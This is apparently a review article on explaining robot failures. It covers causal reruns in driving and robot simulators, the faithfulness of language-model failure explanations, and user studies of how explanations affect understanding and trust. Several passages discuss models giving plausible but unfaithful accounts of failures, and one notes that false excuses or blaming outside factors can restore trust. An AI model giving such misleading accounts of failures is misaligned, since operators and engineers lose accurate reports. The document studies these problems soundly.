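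By this definition, a change counts as preventing the crash even if the car then hits something else, because the program checks only whether the original failure is gone. To repair the scene, one must also check that the car reaches the end of the track.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks, in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles. Responsibility-guided search needed 5% to 78% fewer runs than exhaustive search, depending on the group. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the guided search still took 2,076 runs, compared with 2,816 for exhaustive search.

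They also used the explanations to look for small changes that would have prevented a crash. Their program used a third of its 400 runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to shift the obstacles in them. In the simpler simulator, both the program and random search always found a version of the scene without a crash, but the program made smaller changes. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, its average change was 0.42, compared with 1.03 for random search and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns to predict the car's behaviour from past runs. In the harder simulator, it succeeded more often than the other methods, but not every time. A search usually took between 7 and 20 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a car on the road.

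### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change when moving it slightly might have been enough. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, let the obstacles' positions vary and define an obstacle's responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest minimal change that prevents the crash and involves that obstacle. A tiny change gives a responsibility close to 1.

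In the main example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new definition, the responsibilities estimated from 200 simulated changes were 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55 for obstacles 8, 9 and 7, and 0.38 and 0.36 for the other two. The three highest are also the ones that reproduce the crash by themselves. But an engineer who can't move those three could still prevent the crash by removing either of the other two.

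On another set of crashes with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one. When crashes had several explanations, it also ranked the obstacles in those explanations higher than the old one did in 74 of 75 groups, and tied in the other. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring distance, because the two methods also tried different changes, with one moving obstacles and the other only removing them.

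Engineers also have to choose how to measure distance. Yaacov and colleagues tried two measures of how far the obstacles had moved, and most of the advantage remained with both. The choice would be harder if the variables included weather or light, because they would have to decide how much dimming equals moving an obstacle by a metre.

### Causes inside the policy

The cause may also lie in the policy's network. Researchers can change an activation, one of the numbers in the network's hidden states, and see how the output changes. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, argues that this test isn't enough for a robot, because each action changes what the robot observes next. An investigator should rerun the whole rollout with the activation changed and check whether the failure still happens.

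Ko illustrates this with a made-up policy that drives a robot at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. The failure is coming within 30 centimetres. One component, $h$, detects the person and calls for braking. A second, $s$, wrongly blocks the braking, and a third, $g$, speeds the robot up whenever it is slower than 1 metre per second. The robot's acceleration is

$$a = -2h(1-s) + g, \qquad g = 4\max(0,\, 1 - v)$$

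where $v$ is its speed. With $h$ and $s$ both at 1, the robot never brakes and gets too close after 1.7 seconds.

Examining $h$ shows only that the network detected the person. In the rerun, setting $s$ to 0 for a single step makes the robot brake hard but delays the failure by only a tenth of a second, so the braking doesn't prove that $s$ caused the failure. Setting $s$ to 0 throughout doesn't prevent the failure either. As the robot slows, $g$ counteracts the braking until the two balance at half a metre per second, and the robot still gets too close after 3.3 seconds.

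The failure disappears only if the investigator also holds $g$ at zero, its value in the original rollout. The robot then stops within 25 centimetres, so $s$ is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. The test changes one component and holds another fixed, so the responsibility of $s$ is 1/2, and a repair has to deal with both components.

Ko sets four conditions for a sound test. It must allow changes at any step of the rollout, use only values that some real observation could produce, search for the right components to hold fixed in each incident, and judge the result by the failure itself. None of the existing methods Ko reviews meets all four. Ko's own solution has trouble with the second, as Ko acknowledges, because this policy would never leave $g$ at zero once the robot had slowed down. The conclusion that $s$ is to blame therefore depends on a situation that couldn't arise.

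Nobody has yet shown that such a search is practical for a real VLA, and Ko reports no experiments on one. With only 1,000 candidate components, there are 999,000 ways to change one and hold another fixed. At ten seconds per rollout, trying them all on one simulator would take almost four months. A real policy can have millions of components. Ko suggests shortlisting candidates first and testing the method on policies in which researchers have planted a known fault.

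### Simulators, variables and true causes

All these reruns assume that the simulation accurately reproduces what would have happened. The studies of the car also assume that nothing varies except the scene. In the real world, the same scene may lead to a crash one day and not the next. If a car crashes in 70% of reruns, removing an irrelevant obstacle will still appear to prevent the crash 30% of the time. Investigators could repeat each run, but that would multiply an already large amount of computation.

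All the crashes in the three studies of the car happened in the same simulators that later reran them, so no gap between simulation and reality could distort the explanations. Elimelech and colleagues recommend using simulation this way, to look for crashes before deployment and explain the ones found. For physical robots, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro suggest starting with the simulated network and adapting it with real data if the two disagree too much. Neither approach helps much to explain a crash on a real road if nobody recorded the conditions.

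As in model-based diagnosis, an explanation can include only causes that somebody put in the model. Elimelech and colleagues keep the shape of the track fixed, so their program can't identify a sharp bend as the cause. They argue that changing the track could amount to explaining a different failure. That is reasonable for someone testing the controller, but a road engineer might want to know about the bend.

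Whether something caused a failure can depend on what counts as the same failure. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example from Halpern and Pearl in which heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain didn't cause the fire, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. Similarly, changing $s$ for one step in Ko's example affects when the robot gets too close, but not whether it does. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition of causation right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

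When a failure has several true causes, Yaacov and colleagues would choose which to report according to whether an engineer wants to reproduce the failure or avoid it. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock propose ranking causes by how far they depart from what is normal. If a robot always drops its cubes from 5 centimetres but rarely misses the centre by 1.5 centimetres, the offset is the better cause to report by this ranking, although Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's program happened to find the height first. An engineer might still prefer to hear about the height, because lowering every drop is a one-line change to the program, while fixing the offset requires finding out why the robot sometimes misses the centre.

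## Are failure explanations written by language models true?

Reruns and interventions take time, so many robot systems instead use a language model to explain a failure from its recording. The model will produce a plausible cause whether or not the recording contains evidence for it.

Suppose a robot has to fry an egg, but the pan stays empty because the fridge door was closed when the robot reached for the egg. The explanation "the egg slipped out of the gripper" is plausible, since eggs are smooth, but false. "The fridge was closed" is correct, and it is also faithful if the model based it on a log entry about the door. One can test this by changing the entry. If the explanation stays the same, it is correct but unfaithful. If a faulty detector had recorded an egg in the gripper and then a falling sound, "the egg slipped" would be faithful to the model's information but still wrong.

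When a model separate from the robot's control policy explains a failure, its explanation can faithfully reflect only how that model reached its own verdict. The model receives images or logs, not the policy's internal computation, so it has to infer why the robot acted as it did, as an outside observer would. Only a policy that writes out its own reasoning could report the reasons for its movements.

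### A log for the model to work from

The closed fridge is an example from *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023). REFLECT converts a recording into text in three layers and then asks GPT-4 questions about the text. To make the bottom layer, the program detects the objects in each camera frame and works out how they relate. For instance, one object is "inside" another if more than half of its points lie within the other's outer surface. The program also labels sounds, such as running water or something dropping. The middle layer keeps only the moments when something changed, each with a time and a short description. The top layer keeps only the scene at the end of each step in the robot's plan.

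The program starts with the top layer and asks GPT-4, for each step, whether the robot achieved that step's goal. At the first "no", it gives GPT-4 the middle layer up to that moment and asks for the cause. In one example, the robot tries to put a pot on the stove at 00:44, but its gripper is empty. GPT-4 traces the failure to 00:36, when the log records a falling sound. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the program asks what was wrong with the plan.

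In simulation, with perfect information about the objects, human evaluators accepted REFLECT's explanations as correct and informative for 88% of execution failures and 84% of planning failures. On a real arm with ordinary detectors, the figures were 69% and 79%, from only 30 failures. Liu, Bahety and Song point out that REFLECT is less effective for failures of fine control. If a gripper closes a centimetre short of a bowl, a log of objects and their relations may not record the miss.

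### Learning from staged mistakes

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) trains a VLM to explain failures directly from images, without a log. The training examples come from FailGen, a program that alters successful demonstrations in a simulator so that they fail in one of seven ways. The gripper may fail to close, lose its grip, move to the wrong position, turn by the wrong amount, not turn at all, perform steps in the wrong order, or reach for the wrong object. Because FailGen introduces the error itself, it can fill in the explanation from a template.

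Duan and colleagues fine-tuned AHA on about 49,000 such examples from 79 tasks. The model receives a single image with a row for each camera and a column for each stage of the task. It outputs whether the current step succeeded and, if not, a reason for the failure.

*AHA* acknowledges that its model's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data. That data covers seven types of failure, so the model will probably describe any other type as one of those seven. *RoboFAC* (2025) extends the training to locating the failed step, naming the type of error and suggesting a correction. It shows examples in which its model explains a failure correctly and GPT-4o doesn't, but selected examples can't establish an error rate, and in FailBench even RoboFAC's verdicts were little better than guesses.

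### Several drafts

Robots' logs can supply thousands of success and failure labels with little effort, but somebody has to write each explanation. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed ARMOR to learn from many labels and few explanations. For one simulated dataset, they used 8,000 examples with only a label and 1,000 that also had an explanation.

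ARMOR has one output for the verdict and another for the explanation. In each round after the first, it receives its previous verdict and explanation along with the images, and revises them. It runs three such sequences in parallel and returns the one with the lowest

$$C = H_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,H_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $H_{\text{verdict}}$ is the entropy of the verdict and $H_{\text{explanation}}$ is the average entropy per word of the explanation. A low $C$ means that the model is confident. The revisions stop when $C$ no longer falls.

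On the same simulated dataset, the explanations' average similarity to the reference rose from 0.475 before revision to 0.676 after one round and 0.717 after three. Revision also reduces contradictions. In one example from Qi and colleagues, an ordinary VLM wrote that the robot had moved an object successfully, then gave the verdict "No".

An explanation can agree with the verdict and still be false. Qi and colleagues observe that ARMOR generally corrects its explanation to fit its verdict, because the verdict is more reliable. The explanation may then justify a verdict that the model reached for other reasons. Choosing the most confident sequence doesn't solve this, since a model can be confident about a wrong cause, and ARMOR never compares its explanation with the robot's sensor readings.

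### What the scores miss

REFLECT's evaluators judged each explanation themselves. For thousands of explanations, researchers usually let a program compare each one with a reference. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, possibly with gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

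If the reference explanation is "the gripper closed left of the cube", then "the gripper closed right of the cube" scores 0.86 because it shares six of seven words, even though it gives the opposite direction. "It missed because it was too far left" gives the correct direction but scores only 0.13.

Alternatively, a second language model can rate how similar two explanations are in meaning, a measure called LLM fuzzy match. ARMOR's reported improvement of up to 100% in reasoning is an increase in this score. On one set of warehouse recordings, ARMOR scored 0.503, about double the 0.245 scored by the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning. Claude 3.7, given three worked examples, scored 0.407. On another warehouse set, Claude nearly matched ARMOR, with 0.685 against 0.698. Claude 3.7 was also the judge, so it may have favoured explanations in its own style. Doubling the similarity score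 also does not mean that twice as many explanations are true.

Duan and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge can be lenient. On their main test set, the base model LLaVA-v1.5 was right about success or failure only 8% of the time, yet its answers had a fuzzy match score of 0.648. AHA was right 70% of the time and scored 0.768. Some of LLaVA's verdicts may have counted as wrong only because of their format, since the evaluation extracted verdicts with fixed text patterns.

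Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ViFailback, a system that diagnoses failures and draws corrections on the camera image. Its benchmark includes both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-4o detected failures with 93% accuracy but picked the step where the failure began only 14% of the time. It scored 59% when explaining failures in its own words, as judged by GPT-4o itself. A model can evidently score fairly well on its explanations while rarely identifying the step that went wrong.

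Multiple choice has a different weakness, because the true cause has to be on the list. ViFailback's types of failure are human interference during the task and errors in the plan, in the gripper's position or orientation, or in how far it opens or closes. If somebody knocked the camera before the attempt, the best available answer would be that the gripper was in the wrong position. That is true, but it describes the failed movement rather than what caused it. AHA's templates have the same limit. A technician using a model with a perfect score on either test would therefore still have to find the camera problem.

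### Does acting on the explanation help?

An explanation can be tested by giving it to the robot and checking whether the next attempt goes better, as it should if the explanation is correct. This test needs no reference text, but the robot may succeed because it tried again, or because the model also supplied the right movement. A fair comparison would give the robot the same number of attempts each time and change only the explanation, using the correct one, none, or one from a different failure.

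Liu, Bahety and Song included the version with no explanation. After each failure, GPT-4 made a plan to correct it, with or without REFLECT's explanation. They also tried weaker versions of REFLECT. These are the results for execution failures in simulation:

| Version | Explanations accepted | Corrections that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| Top layer of the log only | 76.7% | 51.2% |
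| Log summarised by GPT-4 | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| One open question about the log | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| No explanation | – | 41.9% |

Corrections succeeded nearly twice as often with explanations from the full REFLECT system as without an explanation. In one example, where a cup was blocking a coffee machine, GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it was given the explanation but repeated the original plan when it wasn't.

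The middle rows are harder to interpret. Evaluators accepted more explanations based on the top layer than on GPT-4's summary, but fewer of the resulting corrections worked. The percentages imply 43 failures, so this reversal could be due to chance. But with one open question, 26 corrections worked and evaluators accepted only 20 explanations, so at least six corrections worked even though evaluators had rejected the explanation. A successful recovery is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was correct.

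Duan and colleagues compared AHA with GPT-4o as a source of feedback for a robot planner. Over 30 trials, the success rate was 36.7 percentage points higher with AHA. Extra attempts don't explain the difference, because both models could give feedback up to three times. But the planner also used each model's verdict on whether a plan met the goal, so better verdicts may account for some of the difference.

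With ViFailback, it is less clear how much the explanation helps. The system monitors a robot run by the policy π0.5 and, when it detects a failure, draws arrows and other symbols on the camera image. In one version π0.5 follows the symbols, and in the other a separate controller moves the gripper to the indicated point. Success rose from 33 of 63 attempts to 46 in the first version, and from 32 to 47 in the second. The main comparison is with robots that received no correction, so it can't separate the benefit of the diagnosis from the benefit of interrupting the policy and directing the gripper to a better place.

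*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes the correction even more direct. Every ten steps, a VLM checks a simulated arm and, if it detects a failure, names the type and outputs a movement that the arm carries out. Over 75 attempts per policy, successes rose from 11 to 28 with OpenVLA, from 68 to 74 with an improved version of it, and from 59 to 62 with π0-FAST. These gains come from the movement, and naming the failure type might contribute nothing. Lin and colleagues also describe cases in which a nudge restarted a frozen arm. A random nudge might sometimes have done the same, but they didn't test one.

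### One key, two hands

*Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) measured what a correct diagnosis adds to recovery. In the simulation, one robot arm turns a key while another pushes a door. The key springs back when released, so the arms have to act together. The push also has to exceed a force that varies between attempts and that no sensor measures. The door can stay shut because one hand was late, because the push was too weak, or for both reasons. Bonin and colleagues determined the cause of each failure from the simulator's records. They then replayed 386 failures with the late hand's delay removed, with a harder push, or with both corrections.

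| Rule for choosing the correction | Repaired at first attempt | Repaired within two attempts | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause and correct it | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Correct one cause, then both if that fails | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Correct the true cause or causes | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Always make both corrections | 297 | 297 | 386 |

A robot that made both corrections every time, without a diagnosis, repaired as many failures as one that knew the true cause. A robot that named a single cause repaired far fewer, because a single correction repaired only 3 of the 119 failures that had two causes. Knowing the cause let the robot push hard 74 fewer times, which matters if a hard push could break the door. Bonin and colleagues could not have distinguished a robot with no diagnosis from one with a perfect diagnosis by counting repairs alone.

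They also gave the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B two camera frames and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late. The answer depended heavily on the wording. Across three phrasings, the AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.976 for the hand with the key and from 0.368 to 0.973 for the pushing hand. Yet a simple classifier trained on the VLM's hidden states detected either delay with an AUROC of about 0.98, so the network contained information that its answers did not reliably reflect.

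Showing the VLM a successful attempt first raised the median AUROC to 0.971 for the key hand and 0.793 for the pushing hand. But when Bonin and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden states that their classifier used, the answers barely changed. So even the correct answers seem to have come from other information in the network. The clues may also be specific to this experiment, because the arms followed a fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, classifiers could no longer detect the late hand well from images.

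### Does written reasoning drive the movement?

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before each action, and an engineer might read it after a failure to learn why the robot moved as it did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) warns that this text can improve a robot's performance without reflecting the process that produced the action. Researchers have mostly checked whether the action matches the text. This check can reveal what *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap, where the robot's movements don't lead to the outcome it planned in writing. But a match doesn't show that the text reflects how the model chose the action, because the model could derive the text and the action independently from the camera image.

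*Fast ECoT* (2025) instead makes the policy act after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how far that action is from the one it chooses after all of them. A large difference suggests that the remaining text affects the action, but stopping the policy partway through its reasoning could itself produce odd actions. The difference was small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, probably because the original OpenVLA had learned to act without any.

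*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) comes closest to testing wrong explanations, because it changes the content of the reasoning. It swaps objects in the instruction to the policy DeepThinkVLA, so that the robot pursues the wrong goal. It then keeps the wrong instruction but replaces the reasoning with what the policy writes when given the right one. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction determines the goal, this raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The reasoning text therefore affects the robot's actions, at least when it identifies the goal.

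*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, the actions depended on which objects the reasoning mentioned, but not on the order of the steps or on spatial terms. If the robot that threw away the thermos had written "pick up the thermos", an engineer could probably take that as evidence of why it failed, whereas "move left because the bottle is on the left" might have had nothing to do with the movement. These results are for reasoning written before an action. An explanation written after a failure can't have influenced the action, so it needs separate tests.

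### Descriptions of what usually happens

An explanation can also be wrong because the model reports what it expects instead of what the image shows. In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 generated images of unlikely events, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Models had to choose between a sentence that described the image and one with the roles reversed. People were right 95% of the time and the leading commercial models 81 to 89%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the VLM that Bonin and colleagues tested and that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned, was right only 38% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was systematically choosing the sentence that described the more familiar event.

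When Qwen3-VL-8B instead described each image freely and a stronger model answered from the description, 76% of the answers were right. As with the late hand, the model had information that it didn't use when answering directly. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering raised its accuracy to 64%. Ling and colleagues used still images without robots, so these figures don't measure errors in failure explanations. But the same bias would make a VLM describe an egg as being in a pan because it should be there according to the instructions.

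### Making explanations easier to check

The best-tested remedy is to give the model a log built from the robot's sensors. When Liu, Bahety and Song replaced REFLECT's descriptions with those of a general image-captioning model, the share of accepted explanations for execution failures on the real arm fell from 69% to 6%. Removing sound instead lowered it to 50%. There were only about 16 such failures, but a drop from 11 accepted explanations to one is unlikely to be due to chance. Errors in the log can still lead to false explanations. If the log wrongly records the fridge as open, for example, nothing in it would lead the model to mention the door.

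A model can also cite when the failure happened, so that a person can check the recording. In simulation, REFLECT gave the right time for 96% of execution failures. GPT-4o chose the right frame for only 47% of ViFailback's failures, so someone has to look at a cited frame before it counts as evidence. ViFailback's own model scored 93% after training on frames that people had marked, but it was tested on recordings from the same project.

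Sometimes the right answer is that the cause is unknown. In Bonin and colleagues' lock task, if the hand with the key was late, the robot could not tell from any sensor reading whether the push would also have been too weak, so any diagnosis of the push would be a guess. The rule that first corrected one cause and then both required no such diagnosis, and within two attempts it repaired as many failures as knowing the true cause did. Abstaining was useful here because the robot could safely try a second time and had only two corrections to combine.

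*When Reasoning Helps Action* proposes TRUST, a system that uses a policy's unfinished reasoning to predict whether the finished reasoning will be correct, and steers the reasoning before the robot moves. This could prevent some mistakes, but the check is itself a learned prediction. Testing a correction gives stronger evidence. For example, Lin and colleagues add a correction to FailSafe's training data only if the task succeeds when the simulator replays the failure with that correction. This shows that the correction works, but not that the accompanying failure type is the only possible cause.

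An engineer could test the explanation about the fridge with a similar intervention, by having the robot try to fetch the egg with the door open and with it closed. The engineer would still need the log to confirm that the door was closed when the robot originally failed.

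## Do explanations help people deal with robot failures?

Even a correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't act on it. Suppose a robot arm stops because a cup is out of reach. A bystander mainly needs to know whether it is safe to walk past and whether anyone has to do anything. An operator, who wants the robot to finish the job, needs to know that the cup is too far away and that moving it closer will help. An engineer needs the cup's measured position and the movements the robot tried, to decide whether to change the software or the kitchen. Accident investigators and regulators also need this evidence.

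Most experiments have tested people without robotics training, either in the operator's position or watching. Far fewer have tested what engineers need. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) point out in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* that homeowners, laboratory technicians and warehouse workers will usually be the first on the scene when a robot fails. Fault diagnosis has mostly served experts, with messages such as "localization mismatch with odometry".

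Explanations can have four effects. People may understand the failure well enough to name its cause, help the robot successfully, trust it more, or come to trust it as much as its real reliability warrants, which researchers call calibrated trust. Studies often treat evidence of one effect as evidence of another. More trust can make things worse, for example when an explanation leads people to rely completely on a robot that drops every third cup.

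### What to include

Das and colleagues tested which information helps people understand a failure. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, for example because the object was missing, hidden from view, too far away or too close to other objects.

The five groups of participants differed in what they were told about the failure. The first group received no explanation. The second was told only which action had failed, such as that the robot could not find the object. The third was also told what in the robot's surroundings had caused the failure, such as that the object was hidden from view. The fourth was told the failed action and the last action the robot had completed, but not the cause. The fifth was told all three.

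Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had answered everything correctly before receiving any explanation. The remaining 70 first judged six failures without explanations, then twelve more with the type of explanation they were assigned. For each failure, they saw a short animation and three still images, then named the cause and suggested a solution. The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the two stages.

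Explanations that described the surroundings helped people identify the cause of a failure significantly more than explanations that didn't, or no explanation. Explanations that included the last completed action also helped more than no explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker because half of the people who received them were also told about the surroundings. The most complete explanations scored highest for identifying both causes and solutions. They were especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the images.

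Das and colleagues don't report a test of the full explanation against the one that left out the robot's last completed action. There is good evidence for including the reason for the failure, but it is less clear that including the last completed action adds much. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, and they chose solutions on a screen, which is easier than helping a robot.

For a second study, Das and colleagues trained a neural network on kitchen scenes to write the full explanation from the simulated robot's state, such as its distance from the object and which actions had succeeded. In office scenes, its sentences matched the correct ones word for word 81.81% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. They then took the version that did best on the office scenes and tested it with people on those same scenes, which favoured the network.

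Of the 41 participants in this study, those who received generated explanations identified causes significantly better than those who received none. They did not do significantly better or worse than people who received hand-written explanations. Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are equally effective, but the study was too small to establish that. With 12 to 15 people per group, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more. For solutions, hand-written explanations were significantly better than none, while the advantage of generated explanations over none fell just short of significance.

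### Before the failure or after it

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given before and after a failure. In the study's videos, a real robot had to pick up a screw and place it in a small parts tray while an experimenter caused problems. The robot gave one of three messages. In the basic message, it said only that it could not complete its task. In the late explanation, given after the failure, it named the action that had failed. For the early explanation, a program checked assumptions during the task, such as that the screw was where the camera had located it. If an assumption was false, the robot reported this and said what it would therefore be unable to do.

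The 186 participants each watched three videos, with a different failure and a different message in each. These are the shares who then chose the right cause from a list:

| Failure | Basic message | Late explanation | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early explanations were clearly better, but probably because of their content rather than their timing. They gave the cause of the failure, whereas the late ones gave only the action that had failed. To isolate timing, researchers would have to play the same sentence before the failure in one video and after it in another. Participants rated the timing of the early explanations as more appropriate, but these ratings partly reflect content, because participants also preferred the timing of the late explanations to that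 of the basic message, which came at the same point.

The late explanation also misled people. When the bin was empty, the robot truthfully reported that it had been unable to detect a screw, but 52% of participants concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had missed them. Only 5% of those who heard the basic message concluded this. An operator who made this mistake would check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

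People also didn't seem to know when they had misunderstood. After the basic message, they chose the right cause only about 39% of the time but rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7. With early explanations, they were right about 73% of the time and rated their confidence at 6.0. A robot therefore can't rely on a helper's confidence as a sign that they have understood the problem.

### Helping a real robot

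Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured whether people gave the right help. Participants worked next to a Baxter robot that moved 16 household objects from a table to a shelf over four rounds. The team arranged for it to fail with nine of them. It could fail to pick up an object that didn't fit its gripper, carry one that was too heavy, or place one on a part of the shelf it couldn't reach.

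The robot explained its failures at three levels of detail. In the shortest version, it named the failed action and asked for help, as in "I can't carry the object" followed by "Carry it for me". In the medium version, it added the cause. In the longest, it also mentioned the last action it had completed and made a more specific request, such as asking the person to put the object on the part of the shelf the robot couldn't reach.

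The amount of detail in the explanation made no difference when the robot couldn't pick something up, because everybody could see the problem and hand over the object. Detail mattered most when the robot couldn't place something. In the first round, 20 of 33 people succeeded with the longest explanation and only 2 of 11 with the shortest. People understood that they had to put the object on the shelf, but often put it on the upper level when it belonged on the lower one.

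The specific request may have helped more than the cause. In the third round, 8 of 11 people who always received the longest explanation placed the object correctly, compared with 5 of 11 who always received the medium one. Both explanations included the cause, which was that the destination was out of reach, but only the request in the longest one specified where the object had to go. The groups are too small to settle this, and the longest explanation also included the last completed action. An experiment that gave some people only the cause and others only the request would be more informative.

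More detail didn't always help. When the robot couldn't carry something in the first round, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the shortest explanation, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the longest. Khanna and colleagues take the medium version's poor result as evidence that extra information can hinder people. But only three fewer people succeeded with the medium version than with the shortest, and everyone who received it succeeded in later rounds.

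Hearing the same long explanation every time is tedious, so the team also tried shortening it from round to round. They conclude that people who had heard longer explanations earlier did about as well with short ones as people who always received the longest. Their figures for placing objects don't support this. In the third round, 8 of 11 people succeeded when they had always received the longest explanation, compared with 4 of 11 after a rapid reduction and 2 of 11 after a gradual one. If the longest explanation and the gradual reduction worked equally well, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would occur only about 3% of the time.

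Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels in the first round, although success did. A designer relying on a satisfaction survey could therefore have chosen the short version, even though most people who received it put objects on the wrong shelf.

### Reasons, excuses and apologies

Much of the research on how people respond to robot failures is about whether they will forgive the robot. The *Human Factors* list in awesome-robot-failure-management includes dozens of studies on customers of hotels, restaurants and other services, with titles about tolerance, forgiveness and intentions to return. These outcomes matter to a business, but they don't show whether the customers understood what went wrong.

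*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust over time in a firefighting game. Halfway through, the robot refused to help the player for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody else out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half of the 38 players received only the message "I'm busy", and the others were told about the evacuation. The robot then helped as before.

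Players' trust initially fell by a similar amount with or without the explanation. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average dropped from 8.0 to 4.7 with it and from 8.1 to 4.3 without it. By the end of the game, players who knew the reason had regained almost all the trust they had lost, reaching 7.9, while the others had regained about half, reaching 6.2.

A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave a less clear result. Trust fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the second drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size. The robot also wasn't broken. Explaining that it had a good reason to be elsewhere may restore trust more easily than explaining that its gripper had slipped.

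A robot's apology can raise trust even if it doesn't explain the failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks inspired by construction work. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust recovered by 44% in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. Ratings of the robot's communication improved most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which makes sense because an apology doesn't make the robot more likely to succeed next time.

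The players in the firefighting game could not check whether an evacuation was under way, so a false excuse would presumably have worked just as well. Webb and colleagues also cite a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which attributing a failure to outside factors repaired trust best. A company that judged explanations only by their effect on trust would have an incentive to blame outside factors for every failure.

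### Betting on the robot

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, the study in which a robot throws away a thermos instead of a bottle, 326 participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss before each of three videos, and rated their confidence in the choice. The study combines the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (great confidence in the coin) to 5 (great confidence in the robot).

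The score fell by 3.4 points on average after the robot pushed the bottle without grasping it, and by 2.5 after it froze. It fell by 0.7 after the robot threw away a stapler, and rose by 0.2 after it threw away the thermos. The evidence that these failures affected the score differently was weak after correction for multiple tests. But 42% of the people who watched the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded. An explanation would have been useful there because it would have lowered their trust.

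Trust recovered without any explanation or apology. After the first video, everybody watched the robot succeed twice, and 95% of them then bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those whose first video ended in failure still had a lower average score than the others (3.9 compared with 4.6). When the robot failed and then succeeded within the first video, its score afterwards was not significantly different from the score after a plain success.

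None of the participants received an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether one would have sped up the recovery. It also can't show whether their trust was well calibrated, because a person controlled the arm remotely in every video and the robot had no success rate of its own. But the bets were reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a robot is should estimate its chance of success at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes. Both estimates are above 50%, and the gap between them justifies some remaining difference between the groups.

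To test calibrated trust, researchers could use two robots, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 95%, and check whether explanations help people rely more on the better one. If explanations raised trust in both robots equally, people would be no better at deciding when to step in.

### When the explanation is wrong

People notice some false explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly. In one version of each scene, the car explained itself accurately, for example by saying it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In a third, it also misdescribed its own action, for example by saying it was merging right when it was slowing down.

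On a scale of 0 to 10, satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.4 to 3.1 when it gave the wrong reason and to 2.2 when it also gave the wrong action. Confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.2 to 3.7 and 2.8 in the same two cases, although the driving was identical. Ratings fell further when the action the car described would have caused a crash.

The loss of confidence in the driving may be reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If an explanation accurately reflects what the car perceived, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian has a perception problem, and the next mistake could affect its driving. The mistake might have nothing to do with the driving if a separate program wrote the explanation, but passengers can't tell whether one did.

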